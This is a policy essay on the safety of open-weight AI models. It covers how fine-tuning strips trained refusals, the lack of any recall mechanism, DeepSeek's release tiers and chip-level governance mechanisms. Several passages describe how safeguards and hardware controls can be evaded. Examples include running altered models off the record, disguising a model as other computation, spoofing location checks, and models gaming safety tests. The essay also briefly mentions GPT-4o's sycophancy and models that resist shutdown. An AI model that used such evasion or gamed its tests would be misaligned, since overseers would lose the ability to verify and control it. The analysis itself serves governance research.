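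The main defences differ sharply in how well they survive further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. The defence that disrupts the processing of harmful subjects quickly stopped working. The models trained on filtered data knew no more about these weapons than before, as one would expect if they had never learned about them.

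Some defences that fail against a determined attacker may still prevent accidents. Hossain and colleagues also ran a much weaker version of one attack, with at most 64 training steps and harmful examples in only 2 per cent of the data. That is roughly what might happen if a few bad examples slipped into a firm's own files. Once the team had tuned its settings against this attack, one defence cut the score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. On a Llama model, the same defence cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41.

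Weak protection of this kind could still be worth requiring, because most firms that adapt a model probably don't want to make it dangerous, just as most pickup owners leave their emission controls alone. But someone has to check the model again after each adaptation, and Casper and colleagues point out that published models often pass through many hands, in several countries, before anyone uses them. It is hard to say which of those people should run the test, or who is responsible if nobody does.

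### No recall

A developer can correct a mistake in a hosted model for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. OpenAI could publish a better version and ask websites to take down the old one, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

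Car recalls are slow and never reach every owner, but the maker knows which vehicles it built, and the authorities know who registered them. Volkswagen could eventually offer fixes for the cars with its test-detecting software. Nobody keeps a register of the copies of a published model, and its developer can't repair them. The safeguards it has on the day of release therefore have to withstand every removal method that anyone invents later, using chips that will probably be cheaper. The developer of a closed model also has to keep up with attackers, but can update its safeguards as new attacks appear.

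As far as Casper and colleagues knew, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing, before release, how deliberately harmful training would affect it. They recommend that developers release models in stages, so that problems come to light before the complete weights are public and the model can no longer be withdrawn. A developer might start with a limited group of users, or publish part of the model and keep the rest on its own servers. However, splitting a model slows it down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

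### Unproven or ruled out?

No safeguard in published weights can be permanent. A neural network that can learn harmless things through further training can also learn harmful ones, and Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at most make this expensive, and the researchers say it is unclear whether anyone can make it expensive enough to matter. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, calls safeguards built into the model promising but "early-stage and technically demanding".

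The evidence is close to showing conclusively that trained refusals do not survive in a model whose weights are public. Outside testing has weakened the designers' claims, and attacks succeeded against all 21 models in the shared test. Only one defence kept harmfulness low throughout a long attack, and it did so on a single model, which it also made much less capable. Most of these models were small, but the few larger ones did no better, and developers of larger models have no obvious advantage that would change the result.

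The $50 and $79 costs of undoing data filtering are both for an attacker who already has the right text. No study has tested what happens when the attacker has to find it. A convincing test would have outsiders try to undo the filtering of a large model without a ready-made collection of documents. Experts would then judge whether the altered model provided any useful information that they could not have found more easily elsewhere. The outsiders would have to be as skilled as the most capable group that wants the result, because only one group needs to succeed. If gathering the text took as much expertise as the dangerous task itself, undoing the filter would gain the attacker very little.

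A rule that published models must refuse dangerous requests would be easy to meet on the day of release but would mean little soon afterwards. A rule that developers must leave certain material out of the training data would cover fewer harms, but it would work more like the rules for tankers under construction. Relatively few developers make large models, and an inspector could check the training data before release, as surveyors check a ship in the yard. Developers don't currently publish enough for an outsider to do this. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies say they filter their training data, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked that the filter had worked.

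## How far do open-weight models weaken a standard that leading developers follow?

Even if every company with a leading closed model adopts a safety standard and keeps to it, other developers can still publish weights, and users can cheaply strip the trained refusals from a published model. People who dislike the standard can use one of these models instead. How much this weakens the standard depends mainly on how capable the published models are and who can run them.

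### Four to seven months behind

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by how long they take to match a closed model's score. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about four months. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks.

Both estimates may understate the gap. Developers sometimes train their models to do well on well-known tests, which raises scores more than usefulness, and a closed developer may have a stronger model that outsiders cannot test.

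Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders some warning. If a closed model proves able to break into widely used software, defenders have perhaps four to seven months to repair the software before an open-weight model can do the same. That may be enough time to fix a browser that updates itself, but not equipment that a hospital replaces every ten years.

But published models may already be dangerous even if they lag behind the leading ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, therefore argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. It finds that these models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. It also finds that agents built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, are 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions.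 The second finding matters most to firms that use DeepSeek agents for honest work, since someone with bad intentions could also alter an American open-weight model.

The lag can also shrink when leading developers delay their own models for safety. According to the Chinese news site Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. If the developers of open-weight models kept up their pace, a two-month delay would halve a four-month lead. The lead would shrink less if those developers depend on the leaders, for example by training on the answers of closed models.

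### What it takes to run the largest models

Not everyone can use a published model, because users also need access to computing power, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*.

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least eight AI chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. A server with eight such chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. Renting one at $3 an hour per chip costs $576 a day, or about $210,000 a year. A person who wants an altered copy for one day can afford that, but has to rent the server from a company that could refuse.

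Smaller models can run without such a company. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) lists other news from the same day, including the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B by Alibaba, a Chinese technology company. The model's name indicates 35 billion weights, which take up about 18 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. That fits on one good gaming graphics card. Compression reduces quality somewhat, and a model of this size is weaker than the largest ones, so the lag for somebody working at home is longer than four months.

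Figures on use are hard to interpret. gpt-oss-120b has 3 million or more downloads a month, but we can't tell from this how many people use it, because servers often download the same model repeatedly and one copy can serve thousands of people. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in a November 2026 headline that Chinese models received nine times as many weekly calls as foreign ones. A call is a request to a model on somebody's server, so the ratio leaves out models that people run privately, and it may include closed Chinese models.

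Open-weight models are widely used. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes global adoption of Chinese open-weight models as wide enough to affect which countries depend on whose technology. Much of that use probably runs through hosting companies, because few users own a suitable server. These companies could check models for a safety feature if they were given a reason to.

Misuse of open-weight models has so far been less visible than their use. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found few concrete cases of serious harm from DeepSeek's models, apart from some reported cyberattacks, and described its V3.2 model as probably not capable enough to be dangerous. CNAS later gave a less reassuring assessment of cyber operations.

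### Ten states with a leak

In the ten-state example, a state that complies loses 5 and gains 1 for every other state that complies. For an AI standard, that gain might be access to the other members' markets and best closed models. Suppose an outsider can get a share *f* of the same gain by running altered copies of published models.

If *k* other states comply, a state gets *k* − 5 by joining and *fk* by staying out, so it joins only if *k* is at least 5/(1 − *f*). With no leak (*f* = 0), five others are enough. At *f* = 0.2 the state needs seven others, and at *f* = 0.4 it needs nine, so all ten must comply. If *f* is above 4/9, the standard cannot hold because a state would stay out even if the other nine complied.

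The formula has the same form as the one for *a*, the benefit that outsiders get from the members' good behaviour, such as a cleaner sea. The two shares, *a* and *f*, add together. If only *a* = 0.25 or only *f* = 0.2 applies, the standard can hold with seven others. If both apply, a state would need 5/0.55, or slightly more than nine others, so the standard fails.

The lag gives a rough estimate of *f*. The estimate assumes that an open-weight model is as good as the best closed model was at the start of the lag, and that a model loses half its value to users every few months as better ones appear. The table gives *f* for three guesses about how fast models lose value, with the number of other compliers a state would need in brackets.

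| Lag | Value halves every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 0.40 (nine) | 0.63 (cannot hold) | 0.79 (cannot hold) |
| 7 months | 0.20 (seven) | 0.45 (cannot hold) | 0.67 (cannot hold) |
| 12 months | 0.06 (six) | 0.25 (seven) | 0.50 (cannot hold) |

If open-weight models lag the leading ones by four months, the standard lasts only if models lose their value very quickly. A software company may well abandon a model after three months, but someone who uses one to summarise letters may not notice for years that newer models are better.

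These values of *f* are upper limits because they assume that altered copies can replace everything members gain. Copies cannot replace the right to sell in a member's market. If half the gain came from market access that gatekeepers control, every value in the table would halve. The highest would be 0.40, and the standard could hold in every case, though it would need all ten states in the worst case. An AI standard that offers members only better models is therefore fragile, but it could last if it also controlled access to customers.

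The table covers states' reasons to comply, not the harm from altered copies. An old model loses customers but stays as dangerous as it was at release, except where defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. A longer lag would therefore make the standard more stable but only postpone the harm.

### DeepSeek's conditions

Open-weight models would weaken the standard less if their developers also held back their most dangerous work. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on when it would hold work back. Cheng (2026) describes the policy in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people, and loss of human control over an AI system. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best existing ones and places it in one of three tiers.

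| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek compares the risk with its red lines, favours safeguards that still work after release, considers releasing in stages, and obtains approval from its ethics committee |
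| L3 | At or above the frontier | The comparison shows a sufficient margin of safety, which DeepSeek documents internally |

DeepSeek rates each area separately, so a model with ordinary overall scores could still reach L3 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek says it will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

A model's tier depends on what others have published. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a cyber test and the best closed one scores 70. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 falls into L2. If a competitor then publishes an open-weight model that scores 66, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it hasn't changed.

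It makes sense to judge a model by its marginal risk, since publishing it adds little danger if people can already download a better one. But every developer can reason this way, so the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. If the strongest published model has already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker one could still count as L1. A series of releases can also add up to a large risk even if each adds little to the one before. DeepSeek apparently saw this last problem, since its policy requires staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

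The L3 rule may rarely apply. A developer that trails by four months stays below the frontier unless it is unusually strong in one area. If it reaches L3, it can wait until the frontier has moved on, so the rule would mostly delay releases. A delay has some value against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the time.

DeepSeek tests open-weight candidates without the filters that protect its own online service. This is more realistic than testing the complete service, but a determined user would also remove the refusals trained into the weights. Testing a model after deliberately harmful training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would better approximate the model such a user ends up with.

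The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says the lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that has only begun. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a margin is large enough, especially because DeepSeek records it internally.

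DeepSeek's ethics committee needs at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that outside experts may join when necessary. Oil-exporting states had the power to check tankers but little reason to use it. A committee of employees may likewise have little reason to use its power when a release would bring in users and investors. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, raises the same doubt about all safety commitments that companies write for themselves.

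DeepSeek also paid for an independent risk assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, which Concordia AI published on 25 November 2026. If the last four digits stand for 13 August, as DeepSeek's usual naming suggests, the assessment appeared more than three months after the model. People could already download the weights by then, so even a serious finding would have come too late to prevent their release.

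On 4 December, a day after publication, Guancha noticed that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, though readers had saved copies. The company gave no public reason. It may have wanted to correct a mistake or may have changed its mind. Until DeepSeek restores the policy or explains the removal, the policy is better evidence of what the company has considered than of what it will do.

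### Would restraint spread?

Like DeepSeek, the large Chinese technology companies Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced measures to reduce the offensive cyber abilities of their advanced models. How long the reduction lasts depends on whether the companies filtered the training data or only added refusals after training.

Three large developers moved in the same direction within a short time, which could be the start of tipping, but they may also have reacted to the same events. The Bulgarian report attributes the change partly to models that now write code and carry out complex tasks on their own, and partly to a framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2026. The framework warned for the first time that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being shut down.

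Disclosure started from a low level. The same report cites a count by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of them, or about 31 models. Some developers may have tested models without publishing the results, so the count is a better measure of disclosure than of how much care developers took.

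Competition between developers also works against tipping. Suppose ten developers could each publish a strong model, and those who do share the users of open-weight models equally. These users are worth 10 in total. A developer who withholds its weights earns 2 by selling access through its own servers.

| Developers who publish | Each publisher earns | Each developer who withholds earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
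| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |

The first developer to publish gains 8. Others follow until about five have published, when there is nothing left to gain by publishing. Unlike in the ten-state example, each developer who holds back makes publishing more attractive to the rest, so restraint does not spread by itself.

Gatekeepers such as hosting companies and business customers could reduce the reward for publishing untested models by refusing them. If these gatekeepers accounted for 80 per cent of users, a lone publisher of an untested model would earn 2 and gain nothing by departing from the standard. This would probably encourage testing more than withholding, since a developer who tests its model can publish it and keep its customers. Port states changed tankers in a similar way, by asking owners to fit separate tanks rather than to stop carrying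 oil.

### Two governments that favour open weights

Governments could restrict the publication of model weights, but the two that matter most have both encouraged it. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict them for now. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish weights, partly so that other countries would build on American models.

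Since DeepSeek released a capable open-weight reasoning model in January 2025, observers have expected the Chinese government to force companies to close their models. Webster points out that Chinese companies have kept releasing open-weight models. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Meinhardt and Nong believe that state support played a substantial role in the success of Chinese open-weight models, but see no guarantee that it will continue.

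The American and Chinese governments each have reason to fear that restricting their own developers would mostly benefit the other country's. If somebody in Brazil cannot download the best American model, they can download a Chinese one, and the American government would have lost influence without making the world much safer. This argument against restricting American developers is weaker if Chinese developers hold back too. DeepSeek's policy is therefore relevant in Washington even if the company never restores the wording to its website.

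CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, and that the federal cybersecurity agency issue warnings about such models. These steps would not require either government to restrict anyone. They would help companies and allied governments avoid dangerous models, but would also alert people who want to misuse them, so the Commerce Department would have to leave some details out of its assessments.

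### Where to put the controls

The case for limiting releases is that nobody can undo one. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be capable of producing images of child sexual abuse. A host eventually withdrew the model, but copies still circulate. Language models will probably cross some dangerous threshold too, and a developer that tests only after release will find out too late. This is a strong argument for testing every capable model before release, even one that is probably harmless. It supports withholding a model only if the tests find something serious and other developers withhold comparable models.

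Khawam, writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, favours controls on infrastructure such as hosting and chips. A government cannot follow every copy of a file, but the largest models need servers that relatively few companies own. These controls would leave researchers free to download and study the weights, and would apply to foreign models as well as domestic ones. They would not reach models small enough to run on a home computer, which become more capable as chips and compression improve.

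The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed a safe harbour for open releases that developers have tested. A safe harbour generally protects a company from legal liability as long as it follows certain steps. The proposal would give small developers a clear standard and reward them for publishing test results, which most Chinese developers have kept to themselves or never produced. It would also lower the cost of adoption below the 5 used in the ten-state example. At a cost of 3 and *f* = 0.4, a state would need only five others to adopt instead of nine.

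A developer could pass a weak test and then bear no responsibility for what its model does. To prevent this, the test would have to cover altered versions of the model, and the developer would have to lose that protection if new ways of altering the model made the old result worthless. The developer could then stop distributing the weights and warn the companies that host them.

Opponents of restrictions, including the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the CNAS paper *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, argue that openness brings security, competition and sovereignty. Outside researchers can examine a published model for flaws that its developer missed or concealed. Competition from open-weight models limits what the leading companies can charge. A hospital or government that runs its own copy keeps its data in-house, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access. DeepSeek gives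 several of the same reasons in the policy that restricts its releases, so it evidently does not think they justify publishing everything.

Most of these benefits don't depend on having the newest model. A hospital that sorts records needs a reliable model it can control, and one that is six months old will usually do. Competition is the exception, because an older model puts less pressure on the leaders' prices. Delaying the open release of the strongest models in areas such as cyberattacks by some months would therefore harm users fairly little and give defenders time to act. A permanent ban would harm users much more, because each year it would cover abilities that had become common elsewhere.

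## What could a safety standard built into AI chips do?

Anyone can download an altered model, but running a large one takes AI chips, which can't be copied like software. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips. If every new chip contained a hardware-enabled mechanism that supported a safety standard, inspectors would not have to track down copies of the model. Engineers have proposed four main mechanisms: location checks, attestation, operating licences, and a second processor that enforces agreed rules. These differ greatly in what inspectors could learn from them about the model a chip is running.

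### Where a chip is

A location check measures how quickly a chip replies to a landmark, a trusted server at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number. As in remote attestation, the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, so the reply must be new and come from that chip.

No signal can travel faster than light, and in optical fibre signals travel at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 km per millisecond. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the greatest possible distance between chip and landmark as

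*r* = ½ρκ*c*

Here ρ is the delay between question and reply, *c* is the speed of light, and κ is the signal's speed as a fraction of *c*. The factor of one half is there because the signal travels there and back.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip is at most ½ × 5 × 200 = 500 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

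A long delay doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because the network may be slow or the owner may have held back the reply. A rule would therefore have to make owners show that their chips are near an approved landmark, and treat any chip that fails as missing. Precision depends on how many landmarks are nearby. In tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 167 landmarks placed an older Nvidia chip within 270 km of its declared site, while a newer chip in a region with more landmarks was placed within 44 km.

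Supporters and critics disagree about whether an owner can cheat a location check. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) argues that attackers can only add delay, which makes the possible area larger and looks suspicious. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that an owner with a fast private line could also shorten the delay. Which is right depends on how the landmark converts delay into distance. Ordinary internet routes are indirect, so a landmark might assume that each millisecond of delay means 60 km. A chip 1,000 km away on a direct fibre line could then reply in 10 milliseconds and appear to be 600 km away. A landmark that used the physical limit for fibre, 100 km per millisecond, would correctly allow for 1,000 km. A radio link is 50% faster than fibre, so a fully cautious landmark would have to allow 150 km per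 millisecond, which would make its answer much less precise.

The check also fails if somebody takes over a landmark, or copies a chip's key to a decoy that stays behind while the chip moves. It cannot track a chip in a crate, because the chip must be switched on and connected. But it is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip's components) would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have run a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is working on its own version.

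Checking a chip's location doesn't show whether the model it runs has safeguards. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for an American bill on location checks, describes them as showing "where chips are, not what they compute". A chip in an approved data centre can run a model whose refusals have been removed as easily as it can run the original. Location checks could still help a safety standard indirectly, by keeping chips in countries that enforce the standard and showing inspectors where to look.

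### What a chip can attest to

Remote attestation goes further because it covers what the chip is running. Nvidia puts a unique key into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. In a protected mode called Confidential Computing, the chip can sign a report on its identity and firmware. With further software, it can also help sign a record of the programs and data an operator loads. An auditor with the full logs could confirm that a company had run a particular model with a particular filter.

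However, an attested record covers only the work that the owner chose to record. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an attestation system can verify how somebody used a chip but cannot stop them from running other software on it. A company could produce perfect records for an approved model, then run an altered one on the same chips without recording it.

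An auditor could look for gaps by comparing the recorded work with the most the chips could have done. In a 30-day month, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the records account for 99 per cent of them, 7,200 are missing. That is far too few to train a leading model, but enough to run an altered model with a trillion weights on an eight-chip server for 900 hours, or more than five weeks. The method is therefore much better for enforcing limits on training than rules about safeguards.

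### A licence that runs out

A chip with an operating licence needs regular permission to keep running at full speed. In one design, the chip keeps an allowance that falls as it works. An authority refills the allowance by signing a message that contains a random number from the chip, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version that spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5 per cent. In another proposal, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

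The authority can't rely on a signal to switch a chip off, because the owner controls the chip's connections and can block any signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that letting permission expire is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. A 90-day licence would let a stolen chip work for up to 90 days. A one-day licence would reduce that time, but a failure at the authority could stop the chips that hospitals and banks use within a day.

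A licence shows only that an authority allowed the chip to run. It would also provide some evidence about the models on the chip if the authority renewed it only after seeing attested records. The authority could then stop the chip by refusing renewal, much as a port can detain a ship, but this would stop the chip's whole workload.

### A second processor that enforces rules

Petrie and colleagues want to combine these functions in what they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The manufacturer would put one or more AI chips, with their memory, in a sealed enclosure alongside a simpler "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving the AI chips would pass through this processor, which would check the work against a set of rules.

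The guarantee processor would also sign a receipt for each piece of work, recording its inputs and outputs. Other guarantee processors could combine these receipts. If three chips contributed to a model, the final receipt might show only that the training stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the exact amount or the developer's methods. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. An agreed group, such as a majority of the participating states, would sign any change to the rules.

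The rules could limit the computation that goes into a model, require a safety test during training, or allow a model to run only with a particular safeguard switched on. Requiring a safeguard would fix a weakness of open-weight models, whose users can leave out a screening program. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only chips with guarantee processors could read them. Users would run the model privately on their own machines, but could not copy the weights, alter them or turn off the screening program.

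| Mechanism | What it can establish | What that shows about a model | What an owner gains by defeating one chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location check | The chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | Nothing | Freedom to move that chip |
| Attestation | The chip's identity, its firmware and any software on record | Whether a recorded model matches a known file | The ability to sign false records as that chip |
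| Operating licence | An authority has allowed the chip to run for now | Nothing, unless renewal depends on other evidence | One chip that runs without permission |
| Guarantee processor | The chip's work followed agreed rules | Its fingerprint, training computation, test results or accompanying safeguards | One chip without rules, and a copy of any encrypted model on it |

Failure is much worse for encrypted models than for the other uses. Extracting the weights from a single chip makes the model available to everybody, while defeating a location check affects only that chip. If 100,000 chips hold an encrypted model and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of having the weights extracted, the chance that it happens to at least one is about 63 per cent.

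### Could a chip recognise an altered model?

A guarantee processor could recognise an approved model by comparing its fingerprint with a signed list as the weights load. But, like a cloud provider with such a list, it would reject a law firm's harmless adaptation or a copy compressed to fit a smaller machine, just as it would reject a model without refusals.

The owner could also try to hide that the chip is running a model. Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, as do many scientific programs, so altered weights could be entered as the data for some other calculation. Petrie and colleagues describe a related problem, that a guarantee processor cannot easily determine whether a network is complete or part of a larger system. A ban on unapproved models would therefore have to cover all unapproved computation.

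In one outline of how this might work, authorities would sign popular models and common simulations as safe, and chips could always run those. Other work would need a licence, except on clusters too small to be dangerous. This exemption would defeat a rule requiring safeguards, because even a model with a trillion weights fits on eight chips, so almost anyone with an altered model could stay below any practical limit. Without the exemption, people would need permission for ordinary programming on a single machine.

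A proposal in Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, has the same limitation. It would allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow connections to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to join a big training run. But the 128 chips could still run 16 copies of an altered model with a trillion weights.

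The guarantee processor could give each unknown model a safety test instead of checking it against a list. It could keep the questions secret from the developer and the weights secret from the tester. Developers have already tried a version of this with existing protected chips. But Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that still work on a model trained to mislead the tester is a very difficult open problem. A model could learn to refuse only the kinds of question that testers are likely to ask, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only during tests.

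### The price of an approved list

An approved list need not reveal what people do with their chips, because the guarantee processor can check the rules locally and report only that the work complied. Full privacy is harder to achieve. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owns each chip and where it is. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension.

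The loss of openness would be larger. Developers publish weights mainly so that others can adapt and study a model without permission, and an approved list would require it every time. Hossain and colleagues, who produced more than 6,000 altered models in their tests, would have needed a licence from an authority that might not welcome the results.

Someone also has to decide which models go on the list. A single government could use it to favour its own companies. A group of governments would be harder for any one interest to control but slower to approve new models. Permanent approval would protect users from losing a model they depend on, but people may discover a dangerous ability in that model years later. If an authority could withdraw approval, it could act on such a discovery, but it would also have power over every user.

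Even a well-run list would not settle what counts as misuse. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for weaknesses in a computer system. The chip performs the same work whether the user means to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. These burdens might be acceptable for a few dozen of the largest training clusters, whose owners already deal with regulators, but they would be very hard to justify for every machine that can run a published model.

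### What physical protection can withstand

Today's protected chips offer little assurance against an owner with a good laboratory. Nvidia did not design Confidential Computing to withstand advanced physical attacks (Tee and Happel, 2026, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*), so an owner might be able to extract the key that both location checks and attestation depend on.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips without stored keys, by running a program whose results depend on the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. The result is promising, but it comes from very few chips, and nobody yet knows whether the differences stay stable as chips age or heat up.

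The program's running time is a further difficulty. It takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made it run 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide moving the chip 2,900 km, given the speed of signals in fibre. The test would need to be much shorter, or much harder to speed up, before it could replace a key in a location check.

How strong the protection must be depends on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes companies avoiding costs, well-funded groups outside government, and states. A company would mostly look for software flaws, and signed firmware can make these harder to exploit. States can open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would probably be too expensive. They pose a greater threat if they can insert a weakness during design or production, because every chip would then have it.

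As with graphics cards, protection depends largely on how much of the work an attacker has to repeat on each chip. Petrie and Aarne describe a design in which damaging the enclosure leaves the chip without the firmware it needs. An attacker who obtained that firmware once, perhaps from a dishonest employee, could unlock every chip of that type.

Sealed enclosures already exist. Petrie and Aarne count four security devices on the market, from IBM and Private Machines, that hold the highest American rating for physical protection. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although an older IBM device failed. AI chips give off far more heat than those devices, which makes them harder to seal. If the aim is only to check past behaviour, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because inspectors would notice damage to many chips. A rule meant to prevent future use needs an enclosure that disables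 the chip before the attacker gets through.

### What is ready and what is not

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms. Some appear in more than one category because a simple version may be ready long before a secure one.

| Readiness | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near term | Location checks by software, chip registers, attestation with existing commercial features |
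| Needs research and development | Counting computation on the chip, guarantee processors, hardware off-switches, attestation that can resist states |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

None of the eight entries in the deployable category needs a new function in the chip. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead. Even so, the gap between the categories is wide. Governments could start location checks fairly soon, but these give no information about models, and the mechanisms that could provide it still need years of work.

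In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart similarly judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. They suggested that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often replace the missing technology. They were more hopeful about one form of guarantee processor, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then attach to existing chips. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured the guarantee-processor design or tested it against physical attack.

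Ansari also argues that time is short. Governments can require a function in every advanced chip only while a few companies in a few countries make them. Chip production may spread, and developers are learning to train models with less compute and across scattered machines. Ansari estimates that this period will end around 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. A chip function would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and then about 4 years to spread widely. Work started in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and early 2034. The fastest schedule would finish just before the pessimistic date, and the slowest about two years after it.

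Those closing dates are scenarios, and a breakthrough in chipmaking or a failed factory could move them by years. Starting research early still makes sense, because research costs little compared with the chips. The dates are a much weaker reason to require a mechanism before anyone has shown that it works.

### Chips already sold

Nobody can add a circuit to a chip that has left the factory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build guarantee processors into their designs. Older chips would then remain useful for developing leading models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years.

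Old chips would remain useful for running altered models much longer than for training leading ones. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and every new chip had the required function, older chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. A developer who relied on them for training would struggle to keep up with the leaders. But the old chips would all still exist, and eight of them could run an altered model. Replacing chips would therefore gradually strengthen a rule on training but do little for safeguards in published models.

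Manufacturers could reach some existing chips sooner with new firmware that adds location checks or licences. Lawful owners might install it if their contracts or future purchases depended on it, but smugglers would not, and the update would not affect chips whose new owners never install it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone.

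Engineers could also attach a guarantee processor to an existing server, for example by replacing the part that connects the server to the network. This would be quicker than redesigning the chip, but an owner could detach the processor more easily. In a similar compromise, MARPOL allowed older tankers to use crude oil washing instead of segregated tanks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls existing chips a challenge but suggests that inspectors could confirm the locations and owners of many of them afterwards. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a method that needs no special function in the chips. An authority would pick chips at random by serial number and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an owner had secretly moved 5 per cent of 2,000 chips, a request for 50 would include at least one missing chip more than 90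 per cent of the time.

Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since data centres already replace failed chips. But at the failure rate they cite, an owner of 2,000 chips replaces only about nine a year, so a request for 50 would be a considerable burden. A request for one chip a year would be easy to meet but would catch the same owner only 5 per cent of the time. Authorities would probably have to save large requests for owners they already suspect.

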